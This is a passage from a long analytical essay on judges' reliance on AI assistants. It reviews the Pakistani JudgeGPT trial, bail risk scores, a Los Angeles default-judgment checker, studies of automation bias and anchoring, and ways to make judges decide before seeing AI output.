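The increase in summarising is less reassuring for the boundary between clerical help and adjudication, because a summary may leave out the exception that would have decided the case. Telkom University reports that one judge in the trial told a journalist they now ask JudgeGPT to "give me the crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it.

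There is much less evidence on delegation. Mehmood and colleagues show the effects of training on judges' intentions in a chart but give no figures in the text. They conclude only that training seems to have made judges more confident about deciding for themselves and asking the AI to implement the decision. They call the comparison group the control group, which can't be right if they mean the judges without JudgeGPT, because those judges had no conversations to classify.

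Telkom University goes further and reports that training lowered the proportion of delegation. That may be true, but the rise in judge-specified tasks does not establish it. Trained judges asked fewer open legal questions, so these tasks could have replaced information requests instead of delegation.

Even if training did lower the proportion of delegating requests, it probably increased their number, because trained judges used the tool much more. If 18% of a trained judge's 200 prompts were delegating requests, that judge sent 36 of them. A judge with generic training sent fewer than 50 prompts in total, so more than 70% would have had to be delegating requests to reach the same number. A course can therefore teach judges to use an assistant more carefully and still increase how often the assistant proposes a ruling.

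### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared 118 districts from 2021 to 2024. For each district, they used the share of judges who were in the first group to receive targeted training. They estimate that raising this share from zero to 100% would add 9,239 resolved cases per district each year. The median district's share was about 20%, which implies 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

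David Autor, an MIT economist who was not involved, called the 6.3% credible, but there are reasons to be more cautious. Which volunteers got the tool first was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Cases closed nationally also rose in 2024, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million. The researchers' method removes any change that affected all districts equally, but not one that was larger in districts with more volunteers.

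The effect also looks too large for the amount of use. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of about a third, or about 18,700 extra cases a month for the first 487 judges. But from March to August 2024, JudgeGPT received about 13,800 prompts a month, some of them for homework. To account for the increase, each prompt, including ones like "fix grammar mistakes", would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average.

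The main variable also has unexplained values. It is a share of judges, which can't exceed 1, but the researchers' summary statistics give it an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. This may be a labelling mistake in one table, but if the same numbers went into the main analysis, a few large districts could account for the result. The effect did stay positive when the researchers left out any one region, and when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges. With all controls included, though, the second result was significant only at the 10% level.

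Judges' written opinions seemed to improve slightly. Judges submitted opinions from before and after the course, and GPT-5-mini compared pairs by the same judge without being told which was newer. It rated the later opinion better in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT.

Two Pakistani lawyers who graded 90 pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the measure was not arbitrary. But the difference between the groups was significant only at the 10% level, and another test did not rule out that access to JudgeGPT had no effect. The sample was only 259 judges, who may have chosen which rulings to submit. The later opinions of judges with JudgeGPT also contained more AI-written text, and a language model may rate that style higher than a litigant would.

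All these results come from an old model. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that newer models would probably produce larger gains. Newer models might also lead judges to delegate more, since a judge has more reason to ask for a ruling if the last one was good.

### Why steady appeal rates do not show who decided

Appeals to other judges within the district courts hardly changed. At median exposure, they fell by an estimated 0.17 or so per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The researchers do not yet know how often higher courts reversed the rulings, because appeals to those courts can take years.

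Mehmood and colleagues use the appeal rate as a rough measure of quality, which is reasonable, but it is not evidence that judges made the decisions. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases herself and the losing parties appeal 19 of them. The next year, she asks JudgeGPT for the outcome of each of 1,000 similar cases and signs whatever it proposes. If the model rules as she would have, the same kinds of parties will lose for the same kinds of reasons, and there will again be about 19 appeals, even though she has stopped deciding cases.

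The appeal rate could also stay the same even if the model changed who won. A creditor who would have won may now lose, and may be just as likely to appeal as the debtor would have been. Parties also can't appeal on the ground that software decided the case if they don't know that it did.

Delegation is also too rare to have much effect on a district's figures. If a fifth of a district's judges had JudgeGPT and delegated in 4% of their cases, and parties appealed those rulings twice as often as others (an invented rate), the district would see about 0.15 extra appeals per 1,000 cases. The doubled appeal rate would be a serious problem in the delegated cases, but the district-wide increase would be no larger than the fall that the researchers describe as less than 1% of the average.

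As in China, there is no record of how judges meant to rule before they saw the output. Experiments on reliance collect this information, but the Pakistani trial did not. Its logs show that a judge asked how to rule, but the classifier was not given the answer or any record of whether she followed it.

### What judges elsewhere report

American federal judges report far less delegation. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). The table shows some of the uses judges reported for themselves.

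| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |
| No use of AI | 51% |

The 1.8% is two of the 110 judges who answered this question. Legal research is the most common use, as it was in Pakistan, where open legal questions and searches for sources together made up about half of the average judge's use.

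The 1.8% of American judges who make decisions with AI is not directly comparable to the 18.1% for delegation in Pakistan, because the American figure is a share of judges and the Pakistani figure is a share of conversations. The Pakistani median allows a fairer comparison. The median judge delegated in 12.5% of conversations, so at least half of the 805 judges must have delegated at least once. In the American survey, only a handful of judges said they used AI to inform or make decisions.

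Part of this gap is probably real. American federal judges have law clerks and much smaller caseloads, while the Pakistani judges had volunteered for an AI course. But part of it probably comes from asking judges about their AI use instead of reading their logs. Fifteen of the American judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they used particular AI tools, then said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work. A judge who asks a chatbot whether to grant bail may also think of this as research.

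About 40% of the American judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some did not know whether their staff used it. The researchers' view of judges in Pakistan is also incomplete, because JudgeGPT's logs don't record what judges ask other chatbots. By May 2026, only 234 of the tool's 1,531 registered users were still active. If the others have moved to ChatGPT, the researchers can no longer see how often those users ask it to decide a case.

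## Estimating how far AI output moves a decision

JudgeGPT's logs could not measure how far an answer moves a judge. To measure that, researchers have to know how she would have ruled without the answer. They can ask her to decide both before and after seeing the output, or show her the output in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the others. The best field evidence of this kind comes from a bail court and concerns a simple risk score. The evidence on language models comes mostly from studies of people who are not judges.

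### Judges who hand over the writing of reasons

Liu and Li ran their experiment with real judges to test whether the Shenzhen workflow reinforces what a judge already believes. The results were mixed and neither confirm this nor rule it out. *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), an article in the university magazine HKU Bulletin, goes further and reports a finding that language models may reinforce judicial bias, but the paper's own wording is safer to rely on.

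In the same article, Liu says he expects the effect because a judge with a convenient drafting tool may write and think less thoroughly, and because she can easily direct the model to write whatever she wants.

Liu's earlier experiments, which did not involve AI, give this some support. Writing reasons reduced judges' bias, while delegating the writing reinforced it. In another of the experiments, Liu made judges wait and deliberate before deciding, which reduced bias about as much as writing did. Writing may therefore reduce bias because it makes judges spend time thinking. If so, a drafting tool does little harm when judges spend the time it saves on the same case, but more when they spend it on the next one.

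When an AI model drafts the reasons for a decision a judge has already made, its influence is hard to measure because the decision doesn't visibly change. Suppose a judge decides for a firm, the model drafts reasons for that outcome, and she signs them. Comparing her decision before and after the draft would show no effect, even if she would have changed her mind while writing the reasons herself. The right comparison is between judges who use AI drafts and judges who write their own reasons.

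### The bail score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw a score and a recommendation, but no text from a language model.

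The researchers had a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only some. They could therefore count how often the judge agreed with a recommendation without seeing it.

Overall, the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the true effect probably lies between 2 and 10 points.

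Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the score. A judge who followed 70% of the recommendations shown would have matched about 64% of them without seeing them. That leaves about 36 disagreements in every 100 cases, and showing the score removed five or six of them, or roughly one in six. An auditor who knew only the 70% figure would greatly overestimate the score's effect.

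The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, as measured by whether people would miss court or offend if released. It would have done worse than the judge if used alone, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues also simulated replacing the judge with a language model, which did worse too, but the simulation did not test how a judge would respond to such a model's advice.

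Decisions can change while accuracy stays the same. So few decisions changed that the error rate could not have changed much even if every change had been a mistake.

The trial also had only one judge, a weakness that more cases would not fix. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (a different Liu), point out that this judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets a score half the time may pay less attention to it than one who always gets it. The judge might also learn the score's patterns and apply them to the odd-numbered cases, making the two groups look more alike. Either behavior would make the measured effect too small.

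Raji and Liu illustrate the first problem with a threshold. Suppose a judge starts following the score only after seeing it in more than 60% of past cases (an invented figure). A trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, but if the court then showed it in every case, the judge would always follow it. Real judges are less mechanical than this, and the Dane County judge did respond somewhat. Still, the 5.6-point estimate is for one judge who saw the score in only some cases.

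### What other studies of risk scores found

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing score shrank over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this evidence and think it should calm fears of automation bias.

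The review covers the field well, but it does not support that much reassurance about court assistants. It deliberately excludes software that generates documents, its evidence is overwhelmingly American, and most of the instruments it covers are simple statistical formulas.

A small average effect can also hide larger ones that cancel out. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of the same studies. In Virginia, the score changed outcomes for defendants labelled low-risk compared with those labelled high-risk, but the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. Judges departed from its recommendations to be more lenient with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants. In a 2018 trial in Polk County, Iowa, which tested the same score as Dane County, decisions moved towards both extremes, with more people released without paying and more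 facing high bonds. A measure of the judges' average strictness would miss much of that movement.

Judges are also capable of following advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Controlled experiments have found anchoring in professional judges, even when the anchor was irrelevant. A study of real sentences, which used errors in calculating the recommended range, had results consistent with anchoring. The small effect of risk scores may therefore have more to do with the scores than with any special resistance from judges.

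### Law students with an assistant that checks claims

A closer match to Mrs Dunn's case comes from Los Angeles. Debt buyers there file claims that most debtors never answer, and the court can then give a default judgment, in which the creditor wins without a contest. Research attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 188 cases in which the court had given judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

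The assistant uses the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. Ordinary software then discards any extract that does not appear in the file. The model uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and links to the pages.

Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute course and then reviewed 12 cases each. The researchers assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were correct on the average requirement about 5.3 percentage points more often and took about 26% less time.

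The requirement on late claims, which also covers the date of the last payment, shows where the gain came from. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report for 204 reviews in each group.

| Reviews of the time limit and last payment | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective claims rejected (of 32) | 29 | 31 |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected (of 172) | 42 | 23 |
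| Accuracy | 78% | 88% |

The assistant helped students find two more defective claims, but mainly it stopped them from rejecting sound ones. This moved decisions on this requirement towards the creditors, and most of the changes were correct. A court that measured only how often reviewers changed their answers could not have distinguished these changes from blind trust in the assistant.

The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. Judging by its accuracy on each of the seven requirements, it made roughly 100 of these in about 1,400. The students were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. But some students followed wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

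These conditions were unusually favourable. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys, and each question had an answer somewhere in about 55 pages. The assistant's checklist also included a check for late claims. In Mrs Dunn's case, the danger was that nobody would ask about the time limit because it was missing from the summary.

### Summaries, drafts and opinions

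Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students each read a legal complaint (the document that starts an American lawsuit), find passages in it and judge its quality. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary, some got AI highlighting in the text, some got both and some got neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss in the quality of their work, whereas summaries made no difference to any measure of performance. Students with both aids were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

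Summaries may still influence judges. The students in this experiment had to work with the text of the complaint, so the summary never replaced reading it. The summary was also only one sentence, which can't take the place of a file the way a full page can, and the students did not decide who should win. The experiment does suggest that highlighting deserves more attention from courts, since a reader can still see the passages that the software did not mark.

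The evidence on drafting is thinner. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 59 law students in which access to GPT-4 made drafting much faster, with little or no change in quality. That is useful to a court manager, but the researchers measured the quality of the documents, not whether GPT-4 changed what the students thought.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside law in which people who used a chatbot to help them write moved towards the opinions in its suggestions, both in the text and in what they believed afterwards. This resembles Re's imagined judge, who changes her mind while an AI tool helps with her prose. A judge bound by statutes and precedents has less freedom to drift than someone writing about an everyday opinion, but the same thing could happen where the law leaves room, as it does with Mrs Dunn's ambiguous email.

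### Pathologists, cadets and online workers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested medical experts on a task similar to their normal work. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to estimate again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

AI help improved the pathologists' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, a pathologist who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because pathologists in a hurry relied more on the prediction. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

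Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people give different estimates of the same image on different days. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the 7% this explains.

To measure anchoring on numbers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose Mrs Dunn's judge first values the ruined ceiling at £1,200, sees that awards in similar cases average £1,900, and settles on £1,550 (all invented figures). The judge has moved £350 out of a possible £700, so the weight is 0.5. The formula fails if the judge's first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero.

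Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards the AI's advice on average. In their own experiment, they used a related statistical model and found that the AI prediction had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's first estimate.

They call this anchoring, but it need not be irrational. They also note that moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally sensible, because two people's errors partly cancel out. This argument is weaker for the ceiling, because the £1,900 is an average for other ceilings and the judge has seen photographs of this one.

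People can also trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer and then received advice that sometimes contradicted it. Neither group followed wrong advice more than 9% of the time, and both were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment measured only mistakes that people made by following advice, so it did not cover mistakes they miss because the software fails to mention them, as happens with an incomplete summary.

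In the largest experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were. They scored each person on seven screens, four of which contained an error.

Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through than the other participants did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this finding as evidence that people avoid the effort of correcting AI. The effect is real but small, and it did not reduce overall accuracy, because these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants.

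The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to notice. If judges are similar, they will be much better at spotting a wrong date in a draft than a misreading of the law on acknowledging debts.

People who liked AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. Early mistakes by the supposed AI did not make participants more careful, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth did not help them catch more errors.

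Because everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, the results can show what makes people miss errors, but not how many errors they would have made on their own.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal job. The other four all used experts on realistic tasks. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, it was much weaker.

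This is a good reason not to apply the online workers' error rates to judges, but it gives less support for assuming that judges are safe, because a judge with hundreds of pending cases also has an incentive to finish quickly. The pathologists were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and they still relied more on AI when they were short of time.

The kind of output probably matters more. A bail judge who ignores a score does no extra work, since choosing cash bail takes as long as choosing a signature bond. A judge who rejects a draft judgment has to write another one. The Shenzhen court reports that software has cut drafting from an hour to five minutes, so a judge there who rejects a draft would spend about 55 minutes more than one who accepts it. Beck and colleagues found a small effect when disagreement meant typing in one number. Their finding doesn't show how large the effect would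 be for an hour's work, but it would be surprising if it were smaller.

A draft also supplies arguments. The Dane County judge got a recommendation and some ratings, which contained little that could persuade. A language model can write three fluent pages on why Mrs Dunn's email acknowledged the debt. Good arguments may help a judge see a point she missed, but even weak ones may make her stop looking. The risk-score studies are therefore a poor guide to drafting tools, although they are the studies with real judges in real cases.

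Some studies count how often people agree with AI, others how often they change their minds, and others how often they end up wrong. The same behaviour can therefore look harmless or alarming depending on which figure a researcher reports.

### Separating justified agreement from over-reliance

An invented example shows how to tell these figures apart. A judge decides 100 small claims, each of which either succeeds or fails. She records a first decision, sees the assistant's recommendation and then gives her final decision. Later, experienced judges who have seen neither her decisions nor the recommendations work out the correct result for each claim.

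| Judge's first decision | Recommendation | Cases | Final decisions that match the recommendation | Meaning of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | Agreement without influence |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 10 | The assistant corrected her |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | 4 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 4 | Both made the same mistake |

The judge's final decision matches the recommendation in 83 cases. In 69 of them she had already reached the same result, so the assistant changes only 14 decisions. Ten of those changes correct an error and four introduce one, so the number of correct decisions rises from 81 to 87.

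Over-reliance can occur only where she was initially right and the assistant was wrong. She switched to the assistant's answer in four of these 16 cases, so her over-reliance rate is 25%. Where she was initially wrong and the assistant was right, she switched in ten of 15 cases, or 67%. In the other five she kept her wrong decision, which is under-reliance.

One researcher could report the same four bad switches as 4% of all cases. Another could report that the judge accepted eight of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%, which includes the four mistakes she would have made anyway. The 7% in the pathology experiment appears to be a share of all 560 estimates, like the 4%, while Beck and colleagues report the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, like the 40%. Comparing their figure directly with the 7% would make the online workers look worse than they were.

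Suppose the judge signs every recommendation without thinking. She is right in 80 cases, one fewer than when she worked alone. Her accuracy has hardly changed, but her over-reliance rate is 100%. Pakistan's steady appeal rates had the same problem, because they could not show who had decided the cases.

As the assistant improves, accuracy becomes even less useful for telling whether the judge made the decisions. If its recommendations were right in 98 of 100 cases, she could sign them all and make only two mistakes, giving the parties more correct results than she could alone. But she would not have found the facts or applied the law in any of them, so the assistant would have taken over adjudication. Low over-reliance is a reason to trust the results, but it does not show that the judge decided the cases.

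For that purpose, a court should also calculate how often the judge switches when she and the assistant disagree. In the table, she switches in 14 of the 31 disagreements, or 45%. The comparable figure for Dane County, derived from the change in agreement, was about one in six. This measure doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a court can use it for sentencing and other discretionary decisions on which good judges differ. However, it doesn't show whether a judge learned from a good argument or gave in.

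### How many cases a court would need

The over-reliance rate in the table is based on only 16 cases, so the measured 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 52%. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, the court would need about 72 cases in which the judge was right and the assistant wrong. If such cases are as common as in the table, the court would need about 450 cases in total, each with an agreed correct answer, and more if the assistant is more accurate, because it would be wrong less often.

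Agreed answers are also expensive to produce. Worledge and colleagues had three trained research assistants check each file independently and took the majority view. This method works for a fact like the date of a last payment, but a majority of three people who read the file would not be a reliable answer key for whether a witness was lying.

Recording a first decision may itself change the result. It gives the judge time to think, which reduced bias in Liu's experiments, and she may be reluctant to contradict what she has written. The measured influence would then be lower than in a court where judges open the draft first. Randomly withholding the output, as in Dane County, avoids this problem but shows only the net change across many cases, not the cases in which a particular judge deferred to the output.

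### Testing a summary that recommends nothing

None of these calculations works for a file summary, because a summary doesn't say who should win and so gives the judge nothing to agree with. A court could instead compare two versions of the same summary. Suppose 60 judges who don't know Mrs Dunn's case each receive a one-page summary and may open her full file. The summary mentions the time-limit defence in paragraph twelve for 30 judges, chosen at random, and omits it for the rest.

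If 24 judges in the first group address the time limit in their rulings but only nine in the second group do (again, invented numbers), the omission has lowered the share from 80% to 30%. The court can also check which judges opened the defence. If most of the second group never did, telling judges to read the underlying documents has not worked. If most opened it and still missed the point, the summary has affected how they read the file.

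## Arranging the work so that the judge decides

If a summary obscures a defence, a court can tell its judges to read more carefully, or it can change what the software shows them and when. Researchers have tested several such software changes, mostly on medical staff and laypeople. The results give some support to having judges commit to a decision before they see the AI's answer, but just clicking "claim allowed" is a poor way to do it.

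### Seeing the AI's answer before or after deciding

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 laypeople to judge how likely defendants in three criminal cases were to be guilty. The witness statements in each case pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgment before seeing the rating, and the other half afterwards.

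In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But when the first group then saw the rating and could confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer. The other group had scored 34% when confirming or modifying the rating, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, ten agreed with the AI, and the other 32 chose "medium". A judge has to find for one side, so a wrong recommendation that only makes her doubtful could still change the result of a close case.

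A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, gave similar results. People who had seen a wrong rating judged nine or ten points further from the evidence on a 100-point scale. Once everyone had seen the rating, the two groups were again about equally accurate. A *decide-first order* therefore protects the judge's first decision, but may not protect the final ruling if she can easily change her mind.

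Professionals seem to stick more firmly to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, while eight made a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the AI's results, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

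When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who saw the AI's output at once were slightly more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The differences and the groups were both small. Diagnosing first took no measurable extra time, with a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI's output at once.

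Doctors in a larger trial did slightly better when they saw the AI's analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85% on average, while those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% without AI. The difference between the groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 57 seconds (about 9%) longer per case, which was also not a significant difference.

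The trial also found that the model anchored on the doctor's answers, even though its instructions told it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it had not. A court that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the judge's decision from the model, because an instruction to ignore it may not work.

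AI can also check finished work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professionals who count brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts were more accurate when the AI reviewed their work afterwards than when it helped from the start, but this approach took longer, and most of them preferred help from the start.

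None of this shows that deciding first gives more accurate results overall. If the AI is usually right, people who see its answer early may do better. The stronger reason for a court to have the judge decide first is that she must decide the case herself, and a record of her view from before she saw the AI's answer is evidence that she did.

### Making the judge commit, and making her write

Asking people to answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so they think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. One design made people answer first, another hid the suggestion until they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

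| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is a fairly small effect (a standardised difference of 0.36). People using a forcing design still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording an answer works better than a short wait.

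A judge also has to give reasons for her decision. If she enters only an outcome and the model writes the reasons, as Shenzhen's workflow allows, she may get a confident justification for a mistake in seconds. Even without AI, judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions that irrelevant facts have influenced, as Liu and Li (2019) found in experiments with serving Chinese judges, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*.

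*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) reports figures from an early version of the experiments on reason-writing. The judges decided a case about a woman who used her car to chase three robbers and accidentally killed one. Some judges also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken, which had no bearing on whether she acted in self-defence.

| What the judge did | Average sentence, told of the bribe | Average sentence, not told | Gap |
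|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons, then decided | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited one minute, then decided | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, as did waiting a minute. But the groups were small, and the reductions were at best marginally significant. In a companion test, the extra fact was a previous offence, which the law does treat as relevant. Writing and waiting did not reduce its effect, so judges had not simply started ignoring unwelcome facts.

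In another of Liu's experiments, some judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict and others wrote them afterwards. The case involved a poor man who had injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. The judges who wrote their reasons first kept closer to the law. A software form that puts the outcome field before the reasons field therefore uses the less careful order.

It is better for the judge to write a few sentences on each disputed question, then enter the outcome, and only then see any AI draft. This has a drawback where the law leaves room for fairness. According to a researcher's summary in Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making*, judges who write justifications tend to follow formal rules more and rely less on discretion based on equity.

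The judge should also be able to record that she is not ready to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit uncertainty after seeing AI advice, even when accuracy earned them money. A judge in doubt about Mrs Dunn's email can ask both sides for further argument, but she may be less likely to do so if a finished answer is already on the screen.

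### Recommendations, options and arguments for both sides

Developers sometimes soften a recommendation by presenting it as a list of options, but this does not make it harmless. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three ways of presenting advice: a recommended treatment, options to consider and options to avoid. Options to avoid had the least effect, but when the AI wrongly warned against good treatment plans, the share of participants choosing those plans still fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Options to consider shifted choices about as much when the advice was bad as when it was good.

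Adding an explanation to an AI prediction may worsen overreliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on AI predictions more when a language model added a persuasive or narrative explanation. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people considerably.

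An alternative is to give the judge the best arguments for each side and no recommendation. The evidence for this is indirect. Liu cites an experiment in which an initial price influenced car experts less if they had to talk about reasons against it. It is reasonable to expect something similar from judges, but the experts had to come up with the reasons themselves, which takes more thought than reading them.

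Presenting both sides evenly can also mislead, because a model can write as fluently for a hopeless argument as for a strong one. Where the parties have made their own arguments, the assistant should show those first. If one side has no lawyer, the assistant could add missing arguments, but it would then be helping to shape the case, so both parties should see the additions and be able to respond.

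### The Los Angeles default-judgment assistant

The assistant built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County shows where a *draft-first order* may be acceptable. It checks claims by companies that buy old debts. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so usually nobody points out when a claim is defective. Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to turn the legal rules into seven requirements, each with sub-requirements.

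Their audit of 188 granted judgments found that the court should have refused 4%, that the company asked for too much money in 10%, and that 32% had errors the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had not rejected any of the 92 on these requirements.

For each requirement, the table shows what law students caught with and without the assistant. The counts follow from the published rates.

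| Requirement | What the file must show | Defects caught without the assistant | Defects caught with it | Accuracy without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | The date of the last payment, with evidence, and a claim filed within four years of it | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 78%, 88% |
| Balance | Sworn evidence of the sum the original lender wrote off | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 86%, 95% |
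| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence of the last known address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 85%, 92% |
| Chain of title | Every later buyer of the debt, with evidence | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 88%, 93% |
| Consistency | A request for no more than the original claim | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 90%, 91% |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract or monthly statement | No defects | No defects | 95%, 98% |
| Sworn declaration | A statement by someone who knows the records | No defects | No defects | 97%, 99% |

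The assistant most improved how well students caught defects in consistency, where they mainly had to compare the sums in two documents. It made no difference to the defects they caught in the chain of title, which takes more reasoning. The trial could not show whether students would catch defects in the last two requirements, because there were none.

The assistant flags a requirement when it doesn't find enough evidence for it, and the court's staff and judges make the final decision. None of the seven requirements covers whether the debtor received the court papers or has a defence that the file doesn't mention. People also remain responsible for interpreting the law. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rule against hearsay (second-hand evidence), and if they adopt it, the developers would have to change the software's checks. Worledge and colleagues designed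 the requirements so that they could change each one separately, but they admit that software can still make a court slower to change its practice.

The user sees the AI's recommendation and evidence before answering the question "Does the case satisfy this sub-requirement?" This draft-first order, applied to one small question at a time, is easier to defend here than in a contested case because most of the answers are on a page the user can open and the judge doesn't have to weigh one witness against another.

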